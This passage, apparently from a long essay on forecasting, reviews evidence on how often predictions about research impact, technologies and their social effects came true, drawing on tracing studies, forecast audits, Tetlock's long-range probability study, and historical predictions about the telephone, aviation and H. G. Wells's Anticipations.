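Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis turned the design around in a 2003 paper in the *American Journal of Medicine*. They searched six leading basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each one by October 2002:

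| Stage reached | Number out of 101 |
| --- | --- |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

In these articles, the people who knew the research best forecast at least a use and a mechanism. Some 20 years later, about 95% of the forecasts had not led to a licensed treatment. Some of the researchers probably did not believe their forecasts very strongly, since hinting at a cure helps to get a paper into a good journal. But a reader who believed the forecasts would have been badly misled.

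Some of the 101 may have needed more time, but probably not many, because findings that had not led to a published human study within ten years seldom led to one later. The count could also miss impacts that the original researchers did not foresee. If a finding failed as a treatment for one disease but gave another group an idea for treating a different one, the study would record a failure.

The paper does not compare these articles with ones that promised nothing. A 5% success rate might still be much better than the rate for the rest of the journals' contents, in which case the promises were somewhat informative. The best predictor of later testing was having an author who worked for a company. Findings with such an author reached clinical trials about eight times as fast. Companies may be good at recognising promising findings, or they may just have the money to test whatever their employees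 discover, and the study's data are consistent with both explanations.

### How long the delays are

Tracing studies differ widely on how long research takes to have an effect, largely because they measure from different starting points. In *Evaluating "payback" on biomedical research from papers cited in clinical guidelines*, Grant, Cottrell and colleagues found that the papers cited in 15 British guidelines for doctors had a median age of eight years. Those papers are mostly the last step before practice. In a 2008 study of 32 treatments, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues started much earlier, with the first description of each discovery. They found a median of 24 years between that description and the first highly cited paper claiming that the treatment worked.

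Tracing every important contribution gives an even longer timeline. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a review of how officials weigh the benefits of animal research, cites a reconstruction of the work behind two recent drugs. The most influential research behind ipilimumab, a cancer drug, comprised 433 papers over 46 years. For ivacaftor, which treats cystic fibrosis, it comprised 355 papers over 47 years.

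| Measured from | Measured to | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directed basic research (Hindsight) | Use in a weapon's development | About 9 years |
| Undirected basic research (Hindsight) | Use in a weapon's development | 20 years or more for some events |
| Nonmission research (TRACES) | A new civilian technology | Most often 20 to 30 years |
| Papers cited in British guidelines | The guideline | 8 years (median) |
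| First description of a discovery | First highly cited paper on the treatment | 24 years (median) |
| First influential paper behind two drugs | Last influential paper | 46 and 47 years |

A forecaster who starts from foundational research usually faces the longer delays. The median delay is 24 years, so a forecast that a new discovery will become an established treatment within ten years will usually be wrong, even for discoveries that eventually succeed.

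### Millions of patents and papers

Computers have let researchers trace whole fields at once instead of a few famous technologies. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles. They measured the distance between a patent and an article by counting the citations that connect them. An article that the patent cites directly is one step away. If that article cites another that the patent doesn't, the second article is two steps away, and so on.

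"The Dual Frontier: Patented Inventions and Prior Scientific Advance" (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) reports that 80% of articles with at least one citation connect to a later patent through a chain of citations, and that 61% of patents connect back to an article. The chains are usually two to four citations long. Computer science is among the fields nearest to patents and mathematics is among the farthest, which is consistent with the long interval between Euler's theorem and its use in RSA encryption.

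The 80% figure does not prove that most research turns out to be useful, because chains of citations are easy to find afterwards. If ten later works cite each article, four steps produce 10,000 chains, and only one of them has to end in a patent. Inventors and patent examiners also cite articles for legal reasons or as background, so the invention may not have depended on them. Predicting the right chain is much harder. If a well-informed reader has a 30% chance of predicting each step correctly, the chance of predicting all four is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

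Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat started with research grants rather than successful technologies, following grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) over 27 years. They reported in 2017 that about 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, while 30% produced articles that patents later cited. Basic and applied grants were about equally likely to produce such articles. This is evidence against the idea that funders can pick useful research by choosing projects with a practical aim, at least in medicine. But a patented invention may never become a treatment, and most patents earn little or nothing.

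In 2025 Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Clancy asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller. They identified the funded grants it would probably have cut, which were those with the weakest scores from expert reviewers. More than half of 557 drugs approved since 2000 had patents that cited at least one paper from these grants. Evidently, the reviewers had not ranked all the useful work highly. But one citation among many is weak evidence that a drug needed a particular grant, and the study does not show that these drugs would have been lost without the grants.

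### Grants that produce something else

Researchers can compare what a grant application proposed with what the research produced. Ohid Yaqub of the University of Sussex and colleagues did this for the NIH by comparing the research categories assigned to grants with those of the resulting papers, and found that papers in categories the grant did not mention were common. A 2019 study of drug and biotechnology companies by Azoulay and colleagues similarly found that more than half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

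Yaqub had earlier sorted unexpected discoveries into four types, using the papers of Robert Merton, the sociologist of unanticipated consequences. Researchers looking for one thing may solve a different problem, or solve the original problem by a route they didn't expect. Researchers with no particular target may find something that solves an existing problem at once, or that becomes useful only when a later problem appears. In terms of the five-part forecast, researchers who reach their goal by an unexpected route were right about the use but wrong about the mechanism. A solution to a future problem is the hardest to foresee, because the forecaster would have to predict the problem as well as the discovery.

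Counts of unexpected papers probably overstate how surprised the scientists were. Applicants have reason to describe one focused project even if they expect to follow up other ideas, and researchers often credit a grant for work it only partly paid for. The categories are also administrative labels, so a cancer researcher whose paper also counts as immunology may have expected this from the start. But most of these grants last only about five years. If researchers' own results often fall outside their plans in that time, the uses other people find for those results decades later must be much harder to predict.

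## Audits of old technology forecasts

Forecast audits avoid the worst selection bias of case histories because they count forgotten failures and famous successes equally. However, published success rates range from under 10% to almost 90%, and much of that range comes from how the auditors chose and scored the forecasts.

### How an audit works

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far it should trust long-range forecasts when deciding what to fund, so it commissioned an audit from a space and technology consultancy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, describes the steps:

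1. Choose the documents. The funder picked 17 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations. One turned out to contain no forecasts of its own.
2. Extract the statements that look at least ten years ahead. This produced 769 forecasts, eight of which were unusable, mostly because they were too vague.
3. Translate loose wording with a fixed dictionary. "Several" means four to ten, "substantial" growth means more than 30%, and a statement that something "may" happen does not count as a forecast.
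4. Find out whether and when each event happened, if possible from two independent sources. The researchers managed this for 435 forecasts.
5. Score the date. A forecast is a hit if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 1990 forecast for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it is a hit if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

A forecast can be a hit under this rule even if its number was wrong. In 1972, one forecast was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was off by about five years, which counts as a hit because the rule allows an error of 8.4 years for a 28-year horizon.

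Success rates varied with the method behind the forecast:

| Method | Hits | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending measured trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or economic models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Forecasts about technology did about as well as most others, with 47 hits out of 128, or 37%. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 out of 91.

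Of the 61 expert forecasts in the table, 60 came from one document, a 1964 Delphi survey by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation. Some were very odd, such as the forecast that soldiers would be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had entered service in 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood such items. It is impossible to tell from the audit whether the experts scored badly because of the survey's questions or because expert judgement is generally weak.

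The results for measured trends also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on which document a forecast comes from. One NASA report that used this method scored 19 out of 28, a United Nations report on city populations 17 out of 40, and a United Nations report on farming 2 out of 10. This spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

### Whether accuracy falls with the horizon

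Mullins found that long-range forecasts were not clearly less accurate than short-range ones. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20 years. But the 30% rule makes long-range forecasts easier to get right, because it allows a 7-year window for a ten-year forecast and a 19-year window for a 30-year forecast.

The audit includes a rough model of guessing that can correct for this. It assumes that an event is equally likely in any of 59 years, so the chance of a lucky hit is the width of the window divided by 59:

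- Ten years ahead: 7/59, or 12%
- Thirty years ahead: 19/59, or 32%

Ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as guesses. Forecasts for 30 years ahead would have needed a success rate well above the observed 36% to do the same, so by this measure accuracy did fall with the horizon. The comparison is rough, because the figure of 59 years is fairly arbitrary.

The audit's claim that every method beat guessing is also too strong. Averaged over all horizons, guesses would succeed 21% of the time under the model, and the expert forecasts succeeded less often than that. The statistical test could only show whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it is not evidence that a method was better.

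An earlier audit by the same group did find that accuracy declined at longer horizons. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, against 14% of longer ones. Both audits used the 30% rule, so the gap between that 14% and the later audit's 33% to 36% probably comes from the documents they included. Neither set of documents was a random sample of forecasts.

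Fye et al. also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Funders may care more about whether and manufacturers about when, so a single success rate can mislead both.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges with scientific and industrial experience rated each forecast on a five-point scale. The top rating was "Bingo", the second was "Okay" and the lowest was "What?", short for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

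About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than half in all other fields.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) compares this result with how sure Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They described a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first list above 83%.

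If the futurists gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The futurists also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so they may have meant their forecasts more loosely. Muehlhauser considers this and still concludes that they were probably hugely overconfident.

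### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher success rate. It covers 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1. A forecast earned full credit if any developed country had tested a complete system of the predicted kind, put one on sale or used one experimentally.

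The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about physical things such as weapons and vehicles.

Several choices made a high score more likely. Kott and Perconti discarded vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats. They gave credit for a working system even if no army had adopted it, and they did not penalise forecasts of things that were nearly ready in the 1990s. Both were also senior managers at the Army Research Laboratory, which depends on the belief that planners can choose research decades ahead. But they graded the forecasts in 2018 for a 2020 deadline, which left slightly less time for the forecasts to come true.

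The study shows that a well-informed person in the 1990s could describe many of the military systems that engineers would later build. It did not count the important systems that nobody described, an omission it calls perhaps its most profound limitation.

### Picks from university laboratories

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) did look for misses in its audit of MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, whose editors named ten emerging technologies in 2001 and another ten in each year from 2003 to 2005. The editors consulted leading researchers and expected their picks to have "a profound impact on the economy". These picks are closer to forecasts from foundational research than the forecasts in most audits, because many were research fields, such as synthetic biology and the study of sugars in cells.

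Funk measured impact by annual sales, mostly in 2015:

| Annual sales | Number of the 40 picks |
| --- | --- |
| Over $10 billion | 4 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 8 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 |
| Under $100 million | 14 |
| Too vague to measure | 7 |

The four largest were data mining, electricity grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Funk also found eight technologies with sales over $10 billion that the magazine had never picked, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. He argues that the editors missed these because they listened to university scientists, who think of new technologies as coming from new science. The missed products mostly combined components that were quickly getting cheaper.

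The date of the audit affects the results. Funk put the market for natural language processing (the use of computers to handle human language) at $1 billion to $5 billion. ChatGPT appeared five years after he published, and the field now looks like one of the magazine's best choices. Funk argues that a forecast is of little use if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true. That may be right for a city choosing a transport system, but the tracing studies found that foundational research often takes longer to have an effect.

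Sales are also a poor measure of some kinds of impact, since a free service can change people's lives without earning much. And the list of misses depends on how each technology is defined. Funk dates smartphones from the iPhone in 2007, but people could buy phones with email and web browsing several years earlier. If he had counted those, he might have left smartphones off the list because they were already too well established for their omission from a forecast to count as a miss.

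### Why forecasts about computing came true more often

Albright found that forecasts about computing and communications were more accurate than those about other fields, and Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Fye et al. found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain why.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 people could already see a steady trend in computing's capability and cost. Better and cheaper machines attracted more users, whose spending funded further improvements. Human hibernation had no such trend, so a forecaster could only hope for a breakthrough.

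When a technology improves fast, a forecast of its use can also be right even if the forecaster misjudges the rate of improvement. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about 93,000-fold over the 33 years from 1967 to 2000. If it doubles every three years, it grows about 2,000-fold. A forecaster who confused these rates would be wrong by a factor of about 45, but would still be right that businesses would use computers everywhere. A forecast of how many computers they would buy would be much less reliable.

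Yet computing also produced all eight technologies that Funk says the magazine missed. Cheaper chips and faster networks made it easy to predict that people would do more with computers, but not which products would succeed. An audit that scores only the forecasts people made will include the correct predictions of greater computer use but omit the products that forecasters missed.

### How much depends on the grader

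Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were correct. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim in an article, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. His article cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, graded that list as it stood when the article appeared and found that 7% of its predictions were correct. The list may not match Kurzweil's 147 predictions exactly, but the graders' standards must also have differed greatly.

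Luu shows how generous rounding can help a forecaster. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had extended a trend, but he started from too high a rate and assumed the rate would increase.

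Luu also scored two other futurists, giving Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's bold predictions. Luu thinks that good forecasters know their subject deeply and study their past errors. But he admits that he chose the more successful forecasters from memory, so this finding is weaker than his low marks for the futurists.

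The large audits also used very different standards:

| Audit | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mullins, technology only | The event came within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
| Albright | Judges rated it "Okay" or better on average | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | Someone had a working system by 2020 | 76% (average credit) |
| Funk | Annual sales passed $10 billion | 10% |

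If one army successfully tested a guided weapon in 2018 but nobody bought it, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast of that weapon as a success and Funk would count it as a failure. We therefore can't use their results to judge whether soldiers are better forecasters than magazine editors.

### Muehlhauser's objections

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's audit for Open Philanthropy and was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. In an essay for the organization, he concluded that we can learn very little about long-range forecasting in general from past forecasting exercises.

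The most basic problem is vague wording. The 1964 RAND survey predicted that between 1971 and 1991 there would be a central store of data with "wide access". The internet could fulfill that forecast in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. The same survey predicted "reliable" weather forecasts without saying how accurate they had to be. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the relevant statistics.

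Old forecasts also seldom come with probabilities, so auditors can't check their calibration.

The third problem is the lack of a baseline, although auditors can sometimes construct one. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 317 parts per million in 1960 to about 327 in 1972, and extending that trend in a straight line gives about 350 for 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast of 380 was closer than the straight line. Auditors would need to make this comparison for hundreds of forecasts, most of which have no measured trend to extend.

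Short-range forecasts are also hard to judge without a baseline. In 2026 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded its own one-year predictions and counted 33 of 69 as right and 13 as partly right. It pointed out that someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without saying anything useful.

The essay adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their work, and that the audits can't isolate why some forecasts were better than others. These objections are strong enough to rule out using any of the percentages above as the general success rate of technology forecasting.

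Comparisons within a single audit are more reliable, because the same graders applied the same rule to both groups. The most convincing finding is that computing forecasts did better than others, since three audits of different forecasts found this, although the computing forecasts may also have been easier or vaguer. Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is convincing too, because the judges would have had to count twice as many forecasts as correct to eliminate it. Both Fye et al. and Mullins found that events were about as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it, so no simple correction, such as adding ten years to every date, would work.

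The advantage of measured trends over expert judgement is less certain, because the same group produced both audits that found it, and the later audit took nearly all its expert forecasts from one survey. Formal models of trends provide a better test. Most auditors scored only whether a technology arrived, so the audits provide little evidence about forecasts of social effects, apart from George Wise's 1976 study of older American forecasts.

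### Probabilities for 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions and requiring probabilities. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year periods ended in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

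The study compared the answers with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat both rules at 10 and 25 years. Their average Brier score across all horizons was 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and other forecasters 0.092, which was not a significant difference.

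Another measure asks how well forecasters separate the countries that changed from those that didn't. Pick one country of each kind at random. The measure is the chance that the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that changed, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, give these results:

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
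| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Forecasting accuracy does not necessarily collapse over 25 years. The specialists gave average probabilities of 71% to 75% to India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers, while the other forecasters gave them just over 50%. Both groups also put Iran near 50%, and Iran has not declared itself a nuclear power.

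This evidence is limited, however. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists, and two of the three successes, India and Pakistan, tested weapons within weeks of each other. Tetlock and colleagues note that if Iran had built a bomb and several of its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance.

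The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear proliferation was easier to predict than border changes because it has a few well-defined requirements, whereas borders change for many reasons. By 1988, physicists had known how to build a nuclear weapon for more than 40 years, so the forecasters only had to judge which governments had the means and the motive. Their task was much more like predicting how an established technology will spread than predicting what people will do with a new discovery.

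## Audits of forecasts about social effects

Someone can foresee a technology and still be wrong about its effects on society. To find out how often this happens, an auditor has to score both kinds of prediction the same way. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, took predictions Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects, and compared them with what had happened since. He counted a prediction as a success if it had come true or was coming true.

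Fewer than half of the predictions came true, a poor result under a generous rule that gave some of them more than 80 years. Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves.

Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. By contrast, the nuclear proliferation specialists Tetlock studied did beat other forecasters. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

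In 1900, the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted that city traffic would run underground or high overhead, and that cities would "therefore" be free from all noise. The prediction was partly right about the technology but wrong about the effect. Mental Floss gives it some credit because many cities built subways, but the streets above them filled with cars.

### Predictions about the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied one technology, the telephone, in much more depth. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he collected predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War by the people who built the system and by journalists, reformers and social scientists.

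Alexander Graham Bell made one of the best forecasts, describing in 1878 roughly the system that telephone companies went on to build. At the time, most telephones were joined in pairs by a private wire. Bell wrote to investors in London that wires would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, and that further wires would later join the offices of different cities.

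Predictions about society had a more mixed record. Elon University lists many that Pool recorded. People said the telephone would help doctors, police and journalists, which it did. Some said it would let people move out of cities. Others argued by 1902 that it made skyscrapers practical, because people no longer had to be at street level to do business. Cities grew both outwards and upwards. People also predicted that contact between nations would bring world peace. The engineer John J. Carty's technical knowledge was relevant to his suggestion in 1891 that telephones might one day work without wires, but not to his prediction that a world telephone system would join everyone "into one brotherhood".

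Some people expected the telephone to defeat crime, and others expected it to help criminals. Pool noticed that the hopeful forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone engineers or experts in law enforcement. For predicting the telephone's effect on crime, knowing how police and criminals worked may have been more useful than technical knowledge.

According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), Pool thought the best forecasters analysed the technology and the market together. This is plausible, because Bell had to work out who would pay for a telephone as well as whether it would carry a voice. But most of the forecasts contained little market analysis, and Pool could identify the good forecasters only after seeing who had been right. Book and Frontani call the difference between good and bad forecasters "somewhat elusive".

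The telephone's effects are hard to establish even in hindsight. Pool wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction" (quoted in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*). The sociologist Claude Fischer later studied in detail how Americans had used the telephone. According to the journalist Rayman, Fischer found it impossible to prove most of the predicted revolutionary changes, and concluded that Americans used the telephone to pursue their existing ways of life.

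People later made nearly the same predictions about the internet. Book and Frontani collected 244 statements about it from 1993 to 1995, and found forecasts that it would make society more democratic and the world smaller. When people expect the same effects from each new way of communicating, they are probably expressing general hopes and fears more than reasoning from the technology. Some of those hopes may come true, but no one in 1876 could have used them to predict how the telephone's effects would differ from the telegraph's.

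### Ogburn's studies for planners

William Ogburn, the sociologist who had helped list simultaneous discoveries in 1922, tried to predict the social effects of new machines systematically. He believed that laws and customs adapt to new machines only after a delay, which he called "cultural lag". For example, fast steel machinery injured workers for years before governments introduced compensation. If officials knew the effects in advance, they could shorten the delay.

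Ogburn directed *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), a US government report of 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. It recommended that planners immediately study 13 inventions. All 13 already existed in some form, so Ogburn's team did not have to predict any discoveries. The team also had reason to think there was time to prepare, because it had calculated that 19 important inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 took an average of 50 years to go from the first working model or patent to important use. On average, they reached practical use after 24 years, commercial success after 14 more and important use after another 12.

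*A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article about the report, gives several of the effects it raised:

| Invention | Possible effect | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical cotton picker | Surplus southern workers flood northern and western cities | Millions of Black southerners moved, partly for other reasons |
| Air conditioning | Southern cities and factories grow, or don't | They grew quickly, with air conditioning as one cause |
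| Television | Theatre in millions of homes, and more propaganda | It reached most American homes by the mid-1950s, but its political influence is disputed |
| Car trailer | Vast numbers of people live and work differently | Some 20 million Americans live in mobile homes, most of which seldom move |

The forecast about the cotton picker looks like the report's best, but the machine was probably not the main cause of the migration north. The report warned that the machine's effect on Black workers might be catastrophic and that southern politics might change greatly. Wartime jobs in the north drew many people away in the 1940s, while most American cotton was still picked by hand in the mid-1950s. Some economic historians think that farmers bought the machines partly because so many workers had left.

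The list of 13 included trailers and steep-climbing aircraft, but it also left out the electronic computer, the jet engine, antibiotics and the nuclear reactor, all of which came into use within ten years. Ogburn's average of 50 years was a poor guide to the timing of the omitted inventions, partly because the war sped up their development.

In 1946 Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which traced how aircraft might change 21 areas of life, from religion to farming. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, a web page on failed predictions, quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell's summary of one chapter, in which Ogburn predicted that aviation would probably reduce births slightly. Some families had put off having a child to afford a car, and he expected others to do the same for an aircraft.

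The comparison with cars was reasonable, but Ogburn's forecast failed because it depended on families buying aircraft. Few ever did, because aircraft stayed expensive and hard to fly. American births rose from under 3 million in 1945 to more than 4 million a year in the mid-1950s, but the baby boom does not itself refute the forecast, since births might have risen even more without aviation.

### Wells's *Anticipations*

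*A Solid B+ for Prediction*, in the Wilson Quarterly, reports an audit of dozens of predictions from H. G. Wells's first book of forecasts, *Anticipations* (1901). Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, judged about 80% of them at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". Many were about society. For example, Wells expected most people to travel in their own road vehicles, marriage to decline and more couples to have no children.

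Wells's reasoning about cities helps explain why he did well. He assumed that a city could spread as far as people could travel in about an hour, which gives a circle of about 50 square miles at a walking speed of 4 miles an hour and about 2,800 square miles at 30 miles an hour. He concluded that faster transport would scatter city workers across the countryside, and that a Londoner in 2000 might live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. Some now commute from that far away. He still got the scale wrong in places. He expected greater New York to hold 40 million people, and it has about 19 million.

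He had no comparable rule for people's beliefs or for relations between men and women. He expected a liberal form of Protestantism to dominate religion, and he apparently never considered that women might take jobs in nearly the same numbers as men.

Crabtree's figures also come from one grader assessing one unusually successful book. Suppose 200 writers in 1901 each made 50 predictions, and every prediction independently had a 40% chance of coming true. The luckiest writer would probably get nearly 60% right without being any better at forecasting than the others. If readers remember that writer as a prophet, an auditor a century later is likely to choose that writer's book.

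Wells's later forecasts are a fairer test, and were less consistent. A novel he published in 1933 was only months off in dating the start of the Second World War. But according to Raritania (2013), a blog, he also thought that the Depression was the final collapse of capitalism and that Roosevelt's New Deal would fail. American output was back to its 1929 level by 1936. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) found the non-fiction predictions of some well-known mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers neither great nor terrible.

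### Why effects are harder to predict

Part of the gap that Wise found may arise because a prediction about the effect of a future technology is right only if the technology arrives and then has that effect. Suppose 45% of predicted technologies arrive, and 60% of those have the expected effect. Then only 27% of the predictions about effects will be right, even though forecasters are better at judging what a technology would do than whether it will arrive. Forecasts about a technology already in use, such as the telephone after 1876, don't have this problem, but they have others.

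The effects of a device depend on what it costs compared with the alternatives. In 1878 William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, said that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. This was a sensible observation about wages, though people often quote it as foolish. It stopped being true as messengers became more expensive and telephones cheaper. The consulting firm McKinsey made a similar mistake about mobile phones in 1981, when it predicted fewer than a million American users in 2001. Caslon Analytics puts the actual number at around 130 million.

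Social effects also depend on laws, and engineers seldom have special insight into those. In an essay published in 1968, Pool predicted that by 2018 a researcher at a computer would be able to combine people's shopping, school and social security records. He left open whether the researcher would have the legal right to do it. In 2018 the law on this still varied between countries that used the same computers.

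A rival technology can take over a predicted use. In the 1890s many people expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into the home. A company in Budapest provided such a service from 1893 and gained more than 6,000 subscribers, but radio later provided the same service more cheaply. A forecast about a lasting need can still be right when the technology changes. Pew Research Center describes a 1982 report that predicted households would send messages, shop and look up information through their televisions or special terminals by 1998. The internet replaced those systems, but people used it for much the same purposes.

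People also adapt in ways that experts in the technology do not expect. A Bell System expert quoted in purple motes' *underestimating intelligence at network edges* (2010) insisted in 1891 that callers could never connect their own calls satisfactorily using automatic equipment. Callers later learned to dial without much trouble. Telephone companies also misjudged what people wanted to talk about. Fischer's *America Calling* found that women were especially keen to use the telephone for social calls, which the industry at first vigorously discouraged and later promoted.

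With so many causes involved, even the most likely outcome may be improbable. Etheredge (1997) recalls in *What Next?* that Pool said that if three possible outcomes had chances of 30%, 30% and 40%, he would predict the 40% outcome and also predict that he would be wrong.

### Whether vague wording explains the gap

Predictions of effects are often vaguer than predictions of machines, so the difference in accuracy could come partly from how auditors handle unclear wording. Take 100 predictions of technologies, 10 of them too vague to check, and 100 predictions of effects, 40 of them too vague. Suppose exactly half of the clear predictions in each group came true:

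| How the auditor treats vague predictions | Technologies | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 45% right | 30% right |
| Leaves them out | 50% right | 50% right |
| As successes | 55% right | 70% right |

The same predictions can make forecasters look worse, equally good or better at predicting effects, depending on how the predictions are scored. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions* quotes Ogburn's report as saying that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities within a generation. Mullins's rules would have excluded that statement because of the word "may", while Kott and Perconti removed caveats and might have scored it as a success. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) evaluates 107 forecasts about 2025. The first is that movement toward "a totally managed environment" will be "substantially advanced", and almost any new environmental law could count in its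 favour.

But vague wording probably does not explain the whole gap, because precise predictions of effects fail too. Caslon Analytics lists a 1981 forecast by the US General Accounting Office that email would put two thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. Email spread widely, but the Postal Service employed more people in 2000 than in 1981.

The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on a 1968 book about the next fifty years. She concluded that most of the machines people expected had been invented, but that most of them had consequences "wildly different" from those anticipated. This is one reader's impression, not a count, but it agrees with what Wise found for an earlier period. One contributor to the book, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, correctly predicted that people would send pictures and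 text and operate computers remotely almost as widely as they used the telephone, but he wrote that he could not guess "what all this will do to the world."

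## Statistical prediction from trends and from the research literature

Unlike most of the old predictions in the audits, a formula gives a definite number for a definite date, and researchers can test it thousands of times by hindcasting. They fit the formula to data up to some past year, forecast the years that followed, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Some formulas extend trends in a technology's cost. Others use patterns in research papers, such as who cites them.

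### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. The general form of Wright's law is:

cost = a × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, and a and w are constants that differ between technologies. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.4, a doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.4), or 0.76, which is a cut of 24%.

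Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction about how fast the number of transistors on a chip would grow. Forecasters now also use the name for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

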